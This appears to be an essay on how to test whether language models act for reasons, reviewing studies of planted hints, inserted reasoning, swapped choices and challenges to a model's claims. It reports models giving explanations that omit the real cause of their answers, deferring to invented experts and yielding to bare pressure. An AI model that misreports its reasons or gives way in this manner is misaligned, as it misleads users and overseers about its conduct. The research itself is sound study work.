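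A more informative test would be whether a model's responses form an intelligible pattern, as Fischer and Ravizza's moderate condition requires. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, sometimes adding a note that said another source had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted only questions that the same model had answered correctly without the note. Models switched to the wrong option 41.1 per cent of the time when the note said an expert had chosen it, and 12.5 per cent of the time when it said a majority had.

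An expert's opinion is a reason to reconsider, and Ravikiran and Vohra don't claim that all this deference is irrational. But the notes offered no evidence that any expert existed. To test whether the models respond to testimony or just to the word "expert", we could add that the expert has since withdrawn the answer, which keeps the word but removes the reason. We could also describe the person's qualifications without calling her an expert, which keeps the reason but removes the word. A model that responds to testimony should stop deferring in the first case and still defer in the second.

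### Explanations that people get wrong

Even a well-designed test of this kind may not show which of several reasons someone acted on. The woman who vacuums at six in the morning tells her neighbour that she has no time later. To check her explanation, we could free up her afternoon and see whether she still vacuums at six, then send the neighbour away and see whether she stops. *Position* (2026) describes the same check for language models, which involves changing the factor that is decisive according to the model's reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies.

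People do badly on such checks. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which people chose among four pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, the pairs were identical, and people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the position of the pair they chose. They cited differences they thought they had noticed.

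In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choices. According to Wu, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident justifications for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu found the same effect with text. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written replies, and four times each they saw the reply they had rejected labelled as their choice. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other people missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they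 may have kept some memory of it.

These experiments show that a person can fluently explain a choice without drawing on whatever led him to make it. They don't show that people choose for no reason, since the man who preferred one face presumably liked something about it. So a false explanation can't by itself prove that a machine doesn't act for reasons, or we would have to conclude the same about ourselves. A fluent explanation is equally weak evidence that the machine does act for reasons.

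Wu also tried the swap on 15 language models, by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4.1 and 33 per cent. Comparing these rates with people's favours the models, because each model had its earlier choice and reasons in front of it, while Johansson's participants had no such record. When Wu cut the earlier answer to a single letter, DeepSeek-R1's rate of acceptance rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although the letter still recorded its choice. Six models still caught nearly every swap.

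### Planted hints and altered reasoning

Reasoning language models write out their working before they answer. Experimenters can rerun a question with a single change to the question or the working, which they can't do with people.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in another, the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. An automated judge found that they acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these runs, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They did so least often (35.5 per cent) when the hint was that they had given the answer themselves in an earlier conversation.

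These rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same runs raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39 per cent for it in 2025, and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young thinks his blunter hints and broader criterion explain part of the difference. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the written reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually not learn about the hint.

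A model could pass this test simply by mentioning every hint it received, whether or not the hint affected its answer. We would need to know how often it mentions hints that left its answer unchanged. If it cites the professor just as often in those cases, the citation is no evidence of why it switched.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, altered the models' reasoning instead. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted an instruction to leave Einstein out into the model's reasoning, written as if the model had produced it. Some of the instructions gave an extreme justification, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. Others gave a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards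 they asked the models why Einstein was missing. The table gives the averages for 50 such lists.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme | Item listed, plausible | Insertion disclosed, extreme | Insertion disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

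The inserted text clearly changed the lists, but the later explanations usually left it out. Some explanations instead cited a wish to include diverse fields. The low disclosure rates may be slightly misleading, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question even when the item had stayed on the list.

It is less clear that the models left Einstein out for the inserted reason. Each insertion contained both an instruction and a justification, and Qwen3-235B followed the instruction about equally often whichever justification came with it, so the instruction may account for nearly all of the effect. To test whether the justification matters, we could keep it and drop the instruction, or replace it with one that doesn't apply to Einstein.

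Written reasoning can matter to a model's answer even when altering a step makes no difference, because the model may correct the alteration. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine models and disrupted it at various points, for example with a wrong calculation, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models mostly reached the right answer anyway, often after writing something like "wait" and checking. The lists in Hao and colleagues' experiment, however, had no correct answer against which to check the insertion.

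Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter measure. Their questions required a model to follow a chain of facts about things with made-up names, so that each step led to the next. They changed one step and counted a success only if the model gave the particular wrong answer that the changed step implied. They did this in two ways:

- They edited the written step. The model Qwen3-4B then gave the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time.
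- They left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with its activity from a run in which the step was different. The predicted answer followed 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they put the same activity in a random place.

So the written steps usually contributed to the answer, but editing the text gave too high an estimate of how often. A model may follow an altered step even if its state when it wrote the original would not have affected the answer. The result also depends on the model. For a smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B, the second method gave 54.8 per cent overall, and its success rate fell from 68.4 per cent on two-step questions to 29.7 per cent on six-step questions. These are small models doing artificial puzzles, so we can't infer from the figures how often a large model's explanation of a medical or moral judgement is accurate.

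Asking a model for more explanation doesn't seem to make its reasoning steps matter much more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that when researchers asked one model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the measure of how much the steps mattered rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

An accurate explanation is possible when there is a record of the reason. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers randomly selected one of a model's possible secret choices and asked the model to explain it. The explanation fitted whichever choice they had selected, much as Johansson's participants defended whichever face they were holding. But when the researchers had already put a choice and a reason for it into the conversation, the model gave that reason.

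### Challenging a claim

A model that gives the true reason for an answer may still drop the answer when someone objects. A third test therefore varies the objection and measures whether the speaker defends, revises or withdraws the claim, and whether the speaker's later conduct fits that response. If Ann had withdrawn her claim that the scarf in the shop was red, but then bought a coat to match a red scarf, we would doubt that she had really withdrawn it.

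Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this on one answer from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. In November 2025 he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the reply as four commitments:

1. Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
2. AI companions can give isolated people genuine comfort.
3. They also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy.
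4. A ban would therefore be disproportionate, and regulation is better.

Muhammad first asked the model to reconsider using terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It called these serious concerns but still recommended regulation, as with social media and dating apps. Muhammad thinks it owed him an explanation of why manipulation didn't undermine its appeal to free choice. He then stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health. The model acknowledged a conflict with its earlier claims and wrote that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never withdrew its claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not revise its own.

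This seems harsh, because the studies were only a supposition, and someone can accept a supposition for the sake of argument without giving up what she believes. The two claims may not conflict either, since cigarettes can comfort people while damaging their health. A fairer challenge would have offered real evidence against something the model had plainly asserted.

Muhammad considers the objection that many people would hedge in the same way. He replies that other people can later hold a person to what she said, whereas the model has no stable record to which it is accountable. That may be true, but it concerns the model's place in a social practice, which no answer to his three prompts could have changed. If the reply is right, he didn't need his test to reach the verdict.

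Larger studies show a more definite weakness. Wu explicitly pressed models to change a preference they had just stated, without misreporting that preference. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent. Models that had firmly corrected a false report of their choice abandoned the same choice under pressure, so they hadn't lost track of it. However, they were choosing the better of two replies. A person might also give way on a close matter of taste to avoid a dispute, and we would worry more if she gave way on a question of arithmetic.

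A model may stand firm for a poor reason. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) describes models that were less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. This effect disappeared when researchers attributed the answer to another model. The models then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Having made a claim is not evidence for it, although a speaker can reasonably take special responsibility for her own claims.

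*Who Flips?* (2026) describes a way to separate the influence of an argument from the influence of its attribution. Researchers first get a model to write an argument for a wrong answer. In a new session, they ask the model the question. If it answers correctly, they show it the argument, either unattributed or labelled as the model's own earlier work. The argument is the same in both cases, so any difference in the result comes from the label.

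We should therefore vary the quality of the challenge as well as whether we make one, because a stubborn system will resist good and bad objections alike, and an agreeable one will yield to both. To pass, a system must hold its position against a bare "Are you sure?" and change it when someone produces a relevant fact. Even a system that does this may only have learned what a good retraction sounds like, so we should also check whether its later conduct matches what it said. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) mentions image generators that draw an elephant when someone asks for a room without one. After a complaint, they may apologize and then include an elephant in the next image too.

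However, carrying a change forward doesn't prove that there was a good reason for it. In some studies Wu cites, experimenters falsely attributed face preferences to people, whose later choices then followed those preferences. In others, experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted those people's voting intentions. The participants acted consistently with commitments they had never made. The third test therefore has to establish both why the change happened and whether it lasted.

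### Keeping to a norm as limits change

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that doesn't rely on a system's self-reports. He starts from Akeel Bilgrami's point that a commitment is more than a disposition, because a committed person is prepared to criticise herself when she falls short and to try to do better. Such attitudes are very hard to find inside a machine, so Fleig-Goldstein looks for a pattern of behaviour instead. Experimenters choose a goal, change one of the system's internal limits, such as its memory or energy, and see whether it switches to the strategy that works best under the new limit. He calls this ability a meta-reflective capacity.

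Suppose a program has to find errors scattered evenly through 100 invoices. A full check of one invoice uses three units of computing and finds every error, while a quick check uses one unit and finds 60 per cent of them. The program must use the same kind of check for the whole batch.

| Computing available | Errors found by full checks | Errors found by quick checks | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
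| 300 units | 100% | 60% | Full |
| 180 units | 60% | 60% | Either |
| 90 units | 30% | 54% | Quick |

If engineers cut the allowance from 300 units to 90, a program that continues with full checks checks only 30 invoices. A program that switches to quick checks does worse than before, but as well as it can with 90 units. It should also switch back to full checks when the engineers restore the allowance. If it makes both switches, it has the capacity over this range of allowances, and Fleig-Goldstein would say that it has a limited commitment to finding errors.

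The test works well for comparing how firmly people hold to a norm. In his example, one vegan eats meat when a restaurant has nothing else, and another holds out until she is starving on a desert island. The second is more committed if every condition that would lead her to eat meat would also lead the first to do so, but not the other way round. The test can also distinguish between two people who eat meat on the island: one who thinks it is wrong but does it from weakness, and one whose principle allows for emergencies. Greater willpower would change only what the weak-willed person does.

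Fleig-Goldstein makes the stronger claim that a meta-reflective capacity is both necessary and sufficient for having a commitment. The invoice program makes sufficiency doubtful, since it would meet this condition with a single line of code telling it to use quick checks below 180 units. Fleig-Goldstein accepts such results, saying only that the commitments involved are very weak. He counts a laptop's low-battery mode as meta-reflection, and he would credit a toaster with a commitment to toasting if it could order its own bread. He is even willing to extend the idea to a stream that flows round obstacles, a case Frankfurt deliberately excluded from purposive behaviour.

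A drug addict who has lost his job and his savings finds cheaper dealers, borrows from new friends and plans his day around the next dose. He adapts skilfully to his limits, so by this test he is strongly committed to taking the drug, and calling his commitment weak does not help. Yet Fleig-Goldstein himself separates commitments from dispositions by pointing out that someone disposed to become addicted need not think that he ought to use the drug. The addict need not think so either, and may regard every dose as a failure.

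It is doubtful for a different reason that adapting is necessary for commitment. A man promises to repay a loan, becomes severely depressed, and neither pays nor looks for another way to pay. His lender can still ask for the money, and he would be wrong to reply that his failure to adapt shows he was never committed. Fleig-Goldstein would say that he had at most a flimsy commitment. His resolve may have been flimsy, but his obligation to repay is not. The proposal seems to measure how firmly something pursues a goal, whereas Brandom uses "commitment" to mean answerability, and either can exist without the other.

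This also affects how much the test can prove. According to Fleig-Goldstein, once we have observed the capacity, it follows deductively that the system has at least a limited commitment. But this follows only if the capacity is sufficient for such a commitment, and the example of the addict suggests that it isn't.

Another problem with Fleig-Goldstein's main example from language models is that it compares two different models. When told that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while the later GPT-4 kept to 6. He treats the false correction as an added difficulty and GPT-4's response as a change of strategy, from deferring to the user to putting truth first. But GPT-4 may just have had a stronger disposition to write "6". To show a change of strategy, we would have to see the same model accept a correction when the user was likely to know better and reject it when he wasn't. Von Recum and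 colleagues came closer by disrupting a single model's reasoning and watching it recover. Random characters or false steps could make the reasoning more than three times as long, and Fleig-Goldstein lists extra computing time among the signs that a system is compensating for a difficulty.

### The file that stayed

Suppose a user asks a software assistant to delete the old files from a project. The assistant deletes eleven and keeps one, a table of prices from 2019, explaining that the billing program still reads it.

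For the first test, experimenters make copies of the project and vary the reasons for keeping the table. In one copy no program uses the table, in another a lawyer needs it for a dispute, and in a third there is a complete backup. They check whether the assistant keeps the table when there is good reason to and deletes it otherwise. If it does, its behaviour is sensitive to several kinds of reasons. An assistant that never deleted tables would still act correctly in some copies, so the experimenters need enough copies where the table should be kept and enough where it should be deleted.

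The second test concerns the explanation. The table's file name happens to include the words "do not delete", and these may be what really saved it. The experimenters vary the name and the billing program separately:

| Billing program reads the file | Name says "do not delete" | Result if the program is the reason | Result if the name is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keeps it | Keeps it |
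| Yes | No | Keeps it | Deletes it |
| No | Yes | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| No | No | Deletes it | Deletes it |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. The experimenters might also insert a false note into the assistant's written reasoning, saying that the billing program no longer uses the table. If the assistant still keeps the file, they should find out whether it went back to check the program before concluding that its written reasoning had no effect on its decision.

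In the third test, the user questions the assistant's claim. She must not simply order it to delete the table, because an order from a file's owner is itself a reason to delete it. She first asks, "Are you sure the billing program reads that?" without offering evidence, and the assistant should point to the line of code that reads the table. She then shows it that the company replaced the program last month, and it should withdraw the claim and delete the table. If an hour later it finds another table that only the old program used, it shouldn't give that program as a reason to keep the table. An assistant that has only learned to apologise is likely to fail this last step.

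For the fourth test, the experimenters give the assistant the goal of deleting every file nobody needs and keeping the rest. They then reduce the amount of code it can read at once, so that it can no longer read the whole billing program in one go. It could search for the table's name, read the program in parts or ask the user. If it stops deleting files, it won't lose anything important, but it will fail to clear out the project. An engineer may have written a rule for this limit, so the experimenters should also try limits she is unlikely to have foreseen, such as a search tool that returns only half its results.

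The assistant may pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose it keeps the table because of the billing program and explains this correctly, but deletes it as soon as the user asks whether it is sure. Its first decision still depended on the reason it gave, even though it didn't stand by the claim. Or suppose it defends and retracts its claims when it should, but a filter elsewhere in the software blocks the deletion of any file larger than a megabyte. The table would have survived because of its size, however well the assistant argued about the billing program.
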